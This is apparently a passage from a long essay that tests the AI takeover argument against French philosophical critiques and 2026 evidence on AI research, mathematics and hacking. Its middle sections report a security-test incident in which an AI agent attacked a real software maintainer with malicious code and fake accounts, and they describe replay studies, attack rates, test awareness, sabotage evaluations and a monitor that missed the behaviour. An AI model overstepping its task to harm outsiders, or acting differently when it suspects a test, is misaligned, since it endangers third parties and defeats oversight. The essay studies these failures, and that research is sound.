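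Narayanan and Kapoor conceded more on alignment than they had in their essay. They agreed that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current path, often in ways that evaluations miss. That is close to premise 4, and it is hard to reconcile with their earlier confidence that a faulty system would fail its tests. The statement concludes that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. This is sound advice, but it does not predict whether companies and governments will follow it when a competitor does not. Carlsmith's estimates of incentives and containment address that question.

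Some of the shared predictions already look outdated. One prediction in the statement was that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on LessWrong, describes a wave of AI solutions to famous open problems in mathematics. Such results would not worry Narayanan and Kapoor much. They had written in their guide that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, since they expect even rapid progress to take effect slowly.

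They made one exception in a footnote to the guide, where they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. At that time they thought researchers were "nowhere close" to it. They also thought it would not produce a superintelligence, because a system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by redesigning itself.

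A year later they had made the subject a priority. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, whose first research question is how to measure progress towards self-improvement. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from change. For instance, if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years, so they ask how trials could be made faster.

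Kapoor and colleagues still hold the core of the thesis. They think that human and organisational change will set the pace, and that alignment is only one defence among many, of which resilience is the most neglected. They doubt forecasts of an explosion because they see a "growing chasm" between tasks that a computer can check, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, and the results could publicly refute their claim.

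### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The normal-technology view would predict this, because when AI takes over writing code, other steps limit the pace of the work. But by the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

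OpenAI's figures look more dramatic. The company published the *pretraining loss* of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code of its own that it had kept out of training. The loss, or log-perplexity, is lower when a model gives a higher probability to each next piece of the text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that:

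0.156 / 0.022 ≈ 7.1

A steady fall of 0.156 a year, in natural logarithms, means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct next piece grows by about 17% a year (e^0.156 ≈ 1.17). At the old rate, it grew by about 2% a year.

The figures do not show what caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, brought two years of delayed research into use all at once. If so, OpenAI was catching up and the line should flatten again, whereas it should keep getting steeper if AI is improving itself at a growing rate. Less than a year of data after the break is too little to tell which explanation is right.

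Loss is also a partial measure. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. The Swedish news site Techkoll reported in December that two broader indices of capability show no break like the one in OpenAI's data. METR researchers hypothesized that models may differ in how well they use longer answers.

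The blogger nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's progress on one of those indices, the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so in late 2025. A self-reinforcing process should produce repeated speed-ups, but each company sped up only once, perhaps when it adopted the same new training method on a large scale.

Tom Davidson disagrees. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he relies on a separate METR study of Anthropic to conclude that AI already accelerates AI research much more than he had expected. He greatly revises his estimate of when AI will fully automate that research, but only moderately revises his estimate of whether an explosion would follow. *AI 2027*'s own scorecard is less favourable to its predictions. According to a discussion in the newsletter Second Thoughts, the scorecard put events at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and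 AI's boost to AI research at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted.

Together, these findings make fast progress in methods more likely than it seemed in 2025, though self-reinforcing progress remains unproven. They strengthen the part of premise 1 about capability, but they offer little evidence on whether people could keep a capable system from gaining power, the question on which Narayanan and Kapoor rest their argument.

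### Compared with the pharmacological critique

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the French critics that superintelligence is a confused idea and that fear of it draws attention away from people and companies. But Narayanan and Kapoor make predictions that are easier to test. They name tasks at which they expect AI not to greatly outperform trained people, and they say which event within the next decade would refute their view. No breakthrough could refute their central claim, which they call "almost tautological", but readers in 2035 will be able to check whether their predictions were wrong. Stiegler and Alombert mostly offer diagnoses. Alombert's claim that people who write with ChatGPT become dependent on it could be tested, but she gives no measure or date by which it would have failed.

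Narayanan and Kapoor have a theory of human intelligence similar to Stiegler's. They write that people are powerful because of their technology and not their biology, and that modern humans are in a sense superintelligent compared with their distant ancestors. Stiegler's account of exosomatization begins from the same observation. He then asks what each new tool does to the people who depend on it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor usually count what a tool adds and assume that the user stays the same. They do list harms, including the erosion of trust, worse working conditions and the concentration of power, and they blame the current path of capitalism in terms that recall Alombert's criticism of the industry. But these are harms that people do to one another with AI, and they don't list the loss of a user's own judgement.

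This difference affects the plan for control. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee company heads leaving most or all big decisions to AI. The post questions how such a technology could be normal. Stiegler would have called this delegation the proletarianization of the chief executive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to supervise the machines but do not explain how the supervisors will keep the knowledge they need.

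Like Alombert, Narayanan and Kapoor want to spread control of AI widely and distrust the large AI companies. They disagree with her about how much AI a society should want. They think its spread through the economy is generally good, and would support it with training, open data and clearer rules on liability. Alombert wants developers to give up general systems altogether, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would let companies build them and would rely on institutions to keep them from gaining too much power.

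## Does the argument need machines with minds or aims of their own?

Gilbert Simondon called the robot of popular imagination a mythical representation. In a passage Alombert quotes, he says people give this double of man "a soul and a separate and autonomous existence", although they design it, build it and use it themselves. She thinks people who expect a superintelligence are still imagining this robot.

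The idea of the robot that Simondon criticizes combines two mistaken beliefs, that there is somebody inside the machine and that the machine can run without people. The takeover argument can easily be made without the first belief, but it is harder to make without the second.

Alombert uses the comparison with a chair, which neither sits nor stands, to point out the first mistake. If a program is not the kind of thing that can be intelligent, it makes no sense to ask how intelligent it is. But a buyer can still ask whether a chair will hold a 120-kilo man, which depends on its joints. Similarly, someone who fears a takeover doesn't have to decide whether a program thinks to ask whether it will find a way around the people trying to stop it.

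Simondon also warned against judging a machine by its results. In her conversation with Verdier and Lemoine, Alombert repeats his example of the pocket calculator, which reaches the same sum as a person by a different process and uses a different number system. This is a good reason not to say that the calculator thinks, but the calculator can still outperform a person at long division.

### The six premises without the mind

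The argument for a takeover can do without words like "mind", "intelligence" and "want":

1. Unless somebody prevents it, companies will run programs whose plans, designs and messages work better than those of the best humans.
2. These programs will keep pushing events toward particular outcomes, and when something blocks one route they will produce another.
3. A program can be very good at this whatever the outcome is.
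4. Training adjusts a program until its measured behaviour is good enough, so the outcome it pushes toward may not be the one its developers intended.
5. Most outcomes become more likely if the program keeps running, gains resources and avoids correction.
6. Some of these programs would defeat every human effort to stop them, and people would never regain control.

The same harm still follows for the same reasons, so the argument passes the same test as the engineer's forecast about the bridge did when she dropped the word "fatigue". Premise 3 even becomes easier to accept. Someone who imagines the machine as a double of man will expect it to have roughly human concerns, including some pity, but according to the orthogonality thesis, we shouldn't assume that it has any. Simondon's criticism does count against the robot of the films, which resents its masters and rebels, but the takeover argument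 doesn't depend on such a robot.

Premise 4 is the hardest to restate without mental terms, because its defenders often say that a system might "pretend" to be safe. The restated claim is that a program may behave one way when its input looks like a test and another way when it doesn't. Alombert can hardly object to this in principle, since she already accepts that a chatbot can deceive people without intending to. Only experiments can show whether real systems behave like this.

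Alombert's account of AI also contains something close to a goal. She told Verdier and Lemoine that recommendation systems and chatbots both calculate what is probable "en fonction d'un certain résultat à obtenir" (according to a certain result to be obtained). She added that weather forecasters don't produce the storms they predict, whereas language software produces the sentences it predicts, and people then conform to them. An AI agent goes further by predicting which action will bring about a result and then carrying out that action.

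She would answer that people choose the result. She says a program only carries out calculations that speaking beings have written. This is true of a pocket calculator but misleading about a modern AI system, whose behaviour comes from training.

### Could Stiegler deny that a program has ends?

Stiegler is less clearly opposed to premises 2 and 3 than his successor is. In a 2018 lecture, Stiegler defined intelligence in a way that does not require consciousness, so he can't reject premise 2 merely because programs lack consciousness. He also held that calculation never settles which ends are worth pursuing. If he is right, calculating faster does not make a machine wiser about ends, which is very nearly the orthogonality thesis.

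Stiegler could reply that a program has no ends at all. The orthogonality thesis assumes that every skilled system can have a final goal, and he might deny this. In the lecture, he separated functions such as understanding and imagination from the higher faculties of knowing, desiring and judging, which use those functions. He called algorithms a "hypertrophy of the understanding". On this view, engineers have enormously enlarged one function and left out desire, so the program can only serve the desires of the people who use it.

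His remarks about death suggest a reason for this. He said that what is at stake in human bodies is their relationship to death. An animal has to find food or it dies, so its goals matter to it, but nothing matters to a program. This may well be right about desire, but premise 2 uses "goal" in a weaker sense, in which a chess program has the goal of winning even though losing does it no harm. The reasoning behind premise 5 also doesn't assume that the agent has a stake in its own survival.

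Stiegler's denial would matter in practice if a machine that had only its user's ends also kept within its user's limits. A hammer stops when the carpenter stops. If a program likewise had only its user's ends, it should not harm outsiders in ways its user never wanted.

Stiegler's theory also gives a reason to doubt that it would stop there. He believed that nobody can delegate interpretation to an automatic system, but every instruction to an AI agent needs interpreting. An agent told to test a company's security has to decide whether the company's suppliers are part of the test. If Stiegler was right that programs cannot make such decisions, giving them long tasks is more dangerous, and his view adds support to premise 4 instead of rebutting premise 2.

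### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 an AI agent got a decision of this kind badly wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could break into simulated computer networks. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its finding that the agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for the worst case.

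Mythos 5's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a practice network. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change. The attempt failed and caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the company regarded the behaviour as severe.

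During the run, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. If it had simply mistaken them for simulations, the incident would be a factual error and tell us little about goals. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode to test this explanation.

An agent on a long task cannot process its whole record at once, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and reworded the parts that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added as many as 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. The model continued its task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator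 without internet access generated fictional results for its actions. In separate trials, the researchers stopped the model and asked it directly about the maintainer.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to usually answer that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued the attack in only three of 25 runs.

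Information about harm to a real person had no visible effect on what Mythos 5 did, while a direct prohibition stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. This pattern fits Stiegler's picture of a powerful calculator that doesn't judge ends, but it conflicts with the reassuring conclusion that such a calculator stays within its user's purposes, because the institute never wanted anybody attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues are also concerned about the three runs in which the prohibition failed, though they note that such limits usually appear in the user's or developer's instructions, not in a summary.

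Verdier had told Alombert that fears of an AI starting a nuclear war always begin from the AI's lack of any grasp of reality. The incident partly supports his view, since a program treated a real programmer as a character in a game. But lack of information cannot be the whole explanation, because the same model could give the right answer when asked.

The researchers call the behaviour a form of "motivated reasoning", a term from human psychology that Simondon would surely have disliked, but they use it for something they could count. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. One was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable models from the same company,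 so weak reasoning ability doesn't explain them. Stated without psychological terms, the finding is that the errors favoured the conclusion that let the task continue.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion allowed them to finish. If so, this is a small-scale example of premise 4, because developers rewarded finished tasks and got a system that finishes tasks in ways that harm other people. The researchers admit that their evidence is indirect, because they do not know the details of the training. They also rely on the model's answers and written reasoning, which they cannot check independently. Simondon's warning about judging a machine by its outputs applies here, and it supports doubts that developers can verify a system's aims.

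The incident is good evidence for premise 2, because Mythos 5 kept looking for other ways to do the task when the intended one failed. It is much weaker evidence for premise 5. The fake accounts were a resource for one task, and the inquiry does not report that the model tried to stay in operation or keep any power afterwards. The institute assigned the task, so the model had not acquired a final goal that nobody gave it. An agent that ignores limits while doing an assigned job could still cause a catastrophe if the job were large and open-ended enough.

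### Two controlled studies and a dispute

One incident might be unusual, so the institute also built 100 simulated security exercises and tested eight models on them. In each exercise, the agent had a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. The researchers recorded whether it then attacked an uninvolved third party and, if it stopped short, what reason appeared in its written reasoning. Anthropic makes the Opus and Mythos models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

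| Model | Runs | Attempted the full attack | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
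| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A model can have a low attack rate for reasons other than restraint. GPT-5.5 never attempted the full attack, but mostly because its reasoning concluded that the attack was impractical. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low because most of its runs hit a length limit and ended early. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models that stop only because of practical obstacles would attack more often if attacking were easier. This could partly explain why the rate rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to the later OpenAI models.

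Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did far better. In the replay of the incident, Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models in the main comparison that never continued the attack. Developers may therefore be learning to train this behaviour out, which would weaken premise 4. But the newer models also noted in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2% of its runs, and noting it generally led them not to attack.

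XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The institute's researchers say they cannot tell, which is the safer conclusion from these data. The bottom rows of the table would look the same whether a model behaved well because it had learned to respect outsiders or because it recognised the tests. To find out which, researchers need tests that the models don't recognise or, as Simondon recommended, a way to examine the process behind the answer.

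The results for GPT-6 Astra are hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was true. It may have attacked because it believed the victims weren't real. The attacks were still outside its task, and the July incident shows why a model's belief that it is in a simulation is a poor excuse for them.

Other experiments found less cause for concern. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage research on AI safety. They confirmed no case of sabotage, although some models often refused to help. In later tests of two newer models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at sabotage. It warned, however, that the models might have recognised the test, and that Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was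 already under way about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6.

The two studies are compatible. In the security exercises, attacking outsiders was a way to finish the assigned task. Sabotaging safety research would not have helped with an assigned task, so a model would have needed some other aim to do it. The evidence so far suggests that these models overstep limits to achieve the aims people give them, but there is little evidence that they have rival aims of their own.

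Anthropic also looked for such behaviour outside these experiments, after four incidents in other security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious, so severe cases seem to be rare. But Järviniemi and colleagues point out that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the four incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

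### Is the machine ever the agent?

The second mistake Simondon describes is to give the machine a separate existence, and his successors can build a stronger objection on this point. Alombert argues that there has never been a purely human intelligence, because people have always thought with tools. She complains that people talk about human and artificial intelligence as if they were two separate entities in competition. If she is right, humanity and the machines are not separate sides that could compete. On this view, a program acts only as part of a whole that includes engineers, companies, users, power stations and laws, so the agent is always that whole and never the machine. Neither she nor Stiegler uses organology against the takeover argument in quite this way, but the objection follows from what they say.

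The July incident seems at first to confirm this. The institute had connected the models to the internet and switched off safeguards that limit their use for hacking. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. According to The Record, the institute conceded that its "evaluation design choices" had enabled the incident "to some degree". The summary that carried the model's work forward was also an outside memory of the kind that Plato's king distrusted, and it passed on the mistaken claim that real people were simulated.

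But an experimenter can change one part of a whole and leave the rest alone. Mythos 5 went on attacking after the researchers corrected the summary, but the attacks stopped when they put Opus 5.5 in the same position. What the whole did therefore depended partly on the model inside it, whatever we decide to call the agent. It also depended on other parts, since the same model without internet access could not have reached anybody outside. Both facts are useful to people who want to prevent another incident.

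Dependence on a larger whole doesn't prevent a takeover either. A general can't rule without soldiers, fuel and a radio station, yet he can still take power from an elected government in a coup. His dependence does give his opponents a way to stop him, for example if the soldiers refuse to leave their barracks. For the organological point to be reassuring, Alombert would have to show that people will be able to refuse a superintelligence in the same way.

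Stiegler did not assume that an organisation made up partly of people will serve people. In the Shanghai lecture, he called social organisations "complex exorganisms", which consist of people and their tools and outlast the individuals in them. He said that they can become destructive and collapse, and that politics exists to fight this tendency.

Suppose an electricity company lets AI systems set its prices, buy its fuel and decide whom to promote. People still repair the lines, sign the contracts and sit on the board, and the company would stop within a day if they went home. Over the years, the systems promote managers who follow their recommendations, and those who object leave. When the board later votes to change course, none of the managers will carry out the decision. The board has lost control of the company, even though no machine has separated itself from humanity and an organologist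 can fairly say that the company is the agent.

If every important institution went this way and nobody could reverse it, the result would be a takeover. Describing the agent differently would not make the takeover any less bad, but it would change how several premises apply.

Premise 2 becomes harder to defend. A company contains many people and programs that push it toward different outcomes, so it may not pursue any one of them for long. The electricity company might drift rather than follow a plan, and drift is easier to interrupt. Premise 5, however, becomes easier to defend, because a company already has money, property and a legal right to acquire more, so an AI system inside it could gain resources without stealing them.

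The effect on premise 6 depends on how much the whole still needs its people. While it needs them, any of them could resist, as soldiers can in a coup. The picture of a lone superintelligence leaves out this advantage, which also suggests keeping people in positions where their refusal would stop the work, rather than where they merely approve it.

An organologist could rightly add that empires and markets escaped human direction long before computers, so the danger is old. But empires and markets could not act without a great many people, and people sometimes refuse, change their minds or die. Replacing them with programs removes some of the chances to stop or redirect such systems. How far this replacement can go depends on whether programs can do the work that now requires people, including the kinds of thought that Stiegler believed no calculation could supply.

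## Can calculation produce the abilities a takeover would need?

Stiegler said that real thought exceeds all calculation. If this limits what machines can do, they may never match the best humans at research or strategy, and premise 1 is false. Two more definite claims also challenge the takeover argument, and either, if true, would weaken it more than any objection to its vocabulary. Alombert and the mathematician Giuseppe Longo hold that language models return the most probable combinations of past text, so they cannot produce anything new. Kevin Kelly holds that intelligence has so many dimensions that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

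### Predicting is different from averaging

Alombert compares ChatGPT to the autocomplete on a phone. She argues that it generates the most likely expressions from averages of past ones, and so eliminates whatever is singular. In her view, such programs cannot invent, because a real invention departs from the norm. She expects them to become even more repetitive as their own output fills the internet and enters their training data.

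Longo gives a more technical account in *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*, a chapter for a book that Alombert co-edited. Longo describes a language model as assigning a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. After "Marie's favourite dish is", it rates "pizza" above "wood". A program that always chose the most likely token would give the same answer every time, so engineers added chance. Longo says they did this to create an illusion of creativity. In *top-k sampling*, the program draws at random from the *k* most likely tokens. In *top-p sampling*, it draws from the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches *p*.

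Suppose a model has learned from a pile of recipes and has to continue the words "Bake at". It gives 180 degrees a probability of 60%, 200 degrees 30%, 160 degrees 9%, and 90 degrees, which suits meringues, 1%. The program's choice then depends on the rule:

| Rule | 180° | 200° | 160° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-k, *k* = 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
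| Top-p, *p* = 0.95 | 60.6% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 0% |
| No cut-off | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% |

The average temperature is

0.60 × 180 + 0.30 × 200 + 0.09 × 160 + 0.01 × 90 = 183.3

None of the recipes uses 183.3 degrees, and none of the four rules could produce it. The model has learned how the recipes vary, not just their average. Alombert and Longo are right about the first three rules in one respect, because each removes the meringue. But without a cut-off, a program that makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of trying 90 degrees at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

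Longo would reply that unpredictable results are not the same as creative ones. He compares them to clouds, which always have new shapes and sometimes look like an elephant. A jazz singer who varies a standard takes a risk in front of her audience, and he thinks this sense of risk shapes what she invents. He is right that random variation is worth little by itself, because someone still has to tell the good tray of meringue from the 299 others.

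### Training on checked results

Developers now automate that selection in a later stage of training called reinforcement learning. The program attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. The checker may be Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, or a set of tests that code has to pass.

Suppose the cook wants meringues, so only 90 degrees earns a reward, and training multiplies the weight of that choice by 1,000. Its new probability is

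(0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99) ≈ 91%

The program now usually makes a choice that was rare in the recipes, because that choice worked. Alombert's description fits the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, but it leaves out the later stage, in which the model learns from which choices work. Checking results also weakens her prediction about repetitive training data, at least in mathematics, because a proof that passes the Lean proof checker is correct even if a machine wrote it.

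Reinforcement has a limit that supports Longo's view. If the model gives an approach a probability of practically zero, the program will never try it, so the checker can never reward it. The model might give really new concepts a probability that low. We can't settle this from the theory of sampling, so we have to look at what the programs have produced.

### The proofs of 2026

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The problem, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), concerns two numbers that can be calculated from a square table. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, they are:

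determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

Larger tables have more products to add up, but the permanent still differs from the determinant only in having no minus signs. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. The new proofs show that this is not true of the permanent. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of a table with *n* rows requires at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, where *c* is a constant, and this eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*.

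Complexity theorists had regarded the VP versus VNP problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks the advance goes far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques, according to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

Longo had written that every new proof in mathematics requires new concepts and structures. The programs that proved VP ≠ VNP either invented some or settled a famous problem without them. Neither possibility helps a critic show that calculation cannot do the research that premise 1 requires.

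He also made a prediction that was easier to test, that language models cannot produce proofs by contradiction because these need longer chains of connections than the models can handle. But Aaronson (2026) points out in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs finish with a *diagonalization*. In the classic example, someone claims to have listed every infinite string of 0s and 1s. A mathematician builds a string that differs from the first entry in its first digit, the second entry in its second digit, and so on. The new string cannot be on the list, which contradicts the claim. Logicians sometimes reserve "proof by contradiction" for a narrower class of arguments, but Longo's reason concerned the length of the chain, and these chains were long enough to solve a problem that people had failed to solve for decades.

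Longo also appeals to the logic of the 1930s, when Kurt Gödel proved that no fixed, consistent list of axioms that a program could write out is enough to prove every truth of arithmetic. The theorem rules out a machine that proves them all from one such list, but it applies equally to a mathematician who sticks to one list, and it doesn't prevent a program from trying new axioms.

Matrix multiplication is an even better test of the claim about averages. In August 2026, the fastest known method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers took about *n*^2.371 steps. In October OpenAI reduced this to about *n*^2.25, and in November it proved that no method can do better. Many researchers had expected the best possible exponent to be 2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). A program that returned the average opinion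 in its training data would have output 2. William Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had never imagined anyone would prove 2.25 optimal.

These successes are part of a wider pattern. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Most of the AI results were not counterexamples, which take patience more than ideas to find. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

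The programs do rely on human ideas. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Longo could call this recombination, but Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and recalled the common saying that mathematicians, too, have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

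Some kinds of invention may still be out of AI's reach. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's programs solved fewer than 10% of the problems the company gave them. In Computational Complexity, he wrote in November that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't find by itself (*Another Step Towards Optiland*, 2026), and in December that readers shouldn't expect an AI solution soon (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026). He also admits that in 2022 he failed to foresee AI finding proofs at all. Even if he is right this time, the limit he describes is far above what Alombert's comparison with autocomplete suggests.

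### Breaking into a network

Mathematical ability alone would not give a machine control over anyone. Breaking into a secure computer network is closer to what a takeover would require. In a December test by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest practice network, which imitated a well-protected company and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models worked without help and did original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken in.

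The models had some advantages. The institute had switched off their safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the models would do against people who notice an intruder and respond. But a program that could only repeat familiar attacks would have had trouble with a network that had no planted weakness.

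### When AI makes writing more alike

Alombert's claim has better support in the area she cares about most, ordinary writing. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories, and they found those by writers with up to five AI ideas about 8% more novel than those by people working alone. But the AI-assisted stories were more similar to one another than the unassisted ones, by about 11% with one idea and 9% with up to five.

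This is the sort of uniformity Alombert predicted, but her explanation does not fit the results of Padmakumar and He's *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023). In their experiment, 38 writers produced argumentative essays, 100 alone, 100 with GPT-3 and 100 with InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, while InstructGPT was a version that OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers. Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written alone, but essays written with GPT-3 were not. The added similarity came mostly from the model's text, since the writers' own sentences stayed as varied as when they wrote alone.

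In this case, the model trained only to predict text preserved variety, and later training reduced it. This weakens Alombert's account of the cause but supports her politics, because companies choose what to reward and could choose differently. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither measured how well a program can solve hard problems. Uniform prose also doesn't protect against a takeover, since a uniform group can still be powerful, as a drilled army is.

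### Results without understanding

A critic can accept all the proofs and still reply that producing results is not the same as understanding. The best outside support for this reply comes from 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, including Terence Tao, Peter Scholze and Cédric Villani. In September 2026 they signed a declaration, posted by Tao (2026) as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They grant that AI can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new insights, which others would then spend years simplifying and teaching. The signatories fear that mass production of answers will disrupt this process, and that ideas from AI will never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians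 take them up.

In *Slow Maths* (2026), Isabelle Gallagher, the head of the French Mathematical Society, compares the use of AI to doping. She describes how colleagues began by asking ChatGPT to check a bibliography and ended by asking it which calculation to do. The comparison is apt when the concern is the purpose of mathematics, but people ban doping because it helps athletes win.

Other mathematicians reject the declaration's ranking of goals. Gowers (2026) explains in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that some see understanding mainly as a means to solving problems. He leads a group in Cambridge that tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and he says language models can now prove theorems without the group's insights. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*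 (2026) that mathematicians have changed their standards of understanding before, for example when they accepted proofs too long for any one person to absorb.

These disagreements hardly affect premise 1. If a program designs a better weapon, the weapon is no less dangerous because the program doesn't understand the design. The reply would matter only if a lack of understanding also limited what a program could do. Cohn (2026) comes close to arguing this in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, which holds that "understanding and utility are inseparable" because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know next. A machine with the same defect could answer questions but not work out which ones to ask, so it would be a poor strategist.

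Cohn, though, is writing about people who receive answers from a machine, not about the machine's own work. A program that breaks into an unfamiliar network has to decide at every step what to find out next. Either the Astra models had enough understanding to do that, or the task did not require such understanding. The declaration makes a serious case about what mathematics is for and supports Alombert's fears for human knowledge. But it is weak evidence that machines cannot plan, because it opens by conceding how much they can do.

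### Kelly's many dimensions

Stiegler drew on Kelly's essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, which was first published in 2017 and is on Kelly's blog, The Technium. Besides claiming that intelligence is not a single scale, Kelly claims that no mind is general-purpose, that imitating human thought in another material will cost too much, that every dimension of intelligence has a limit, and that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

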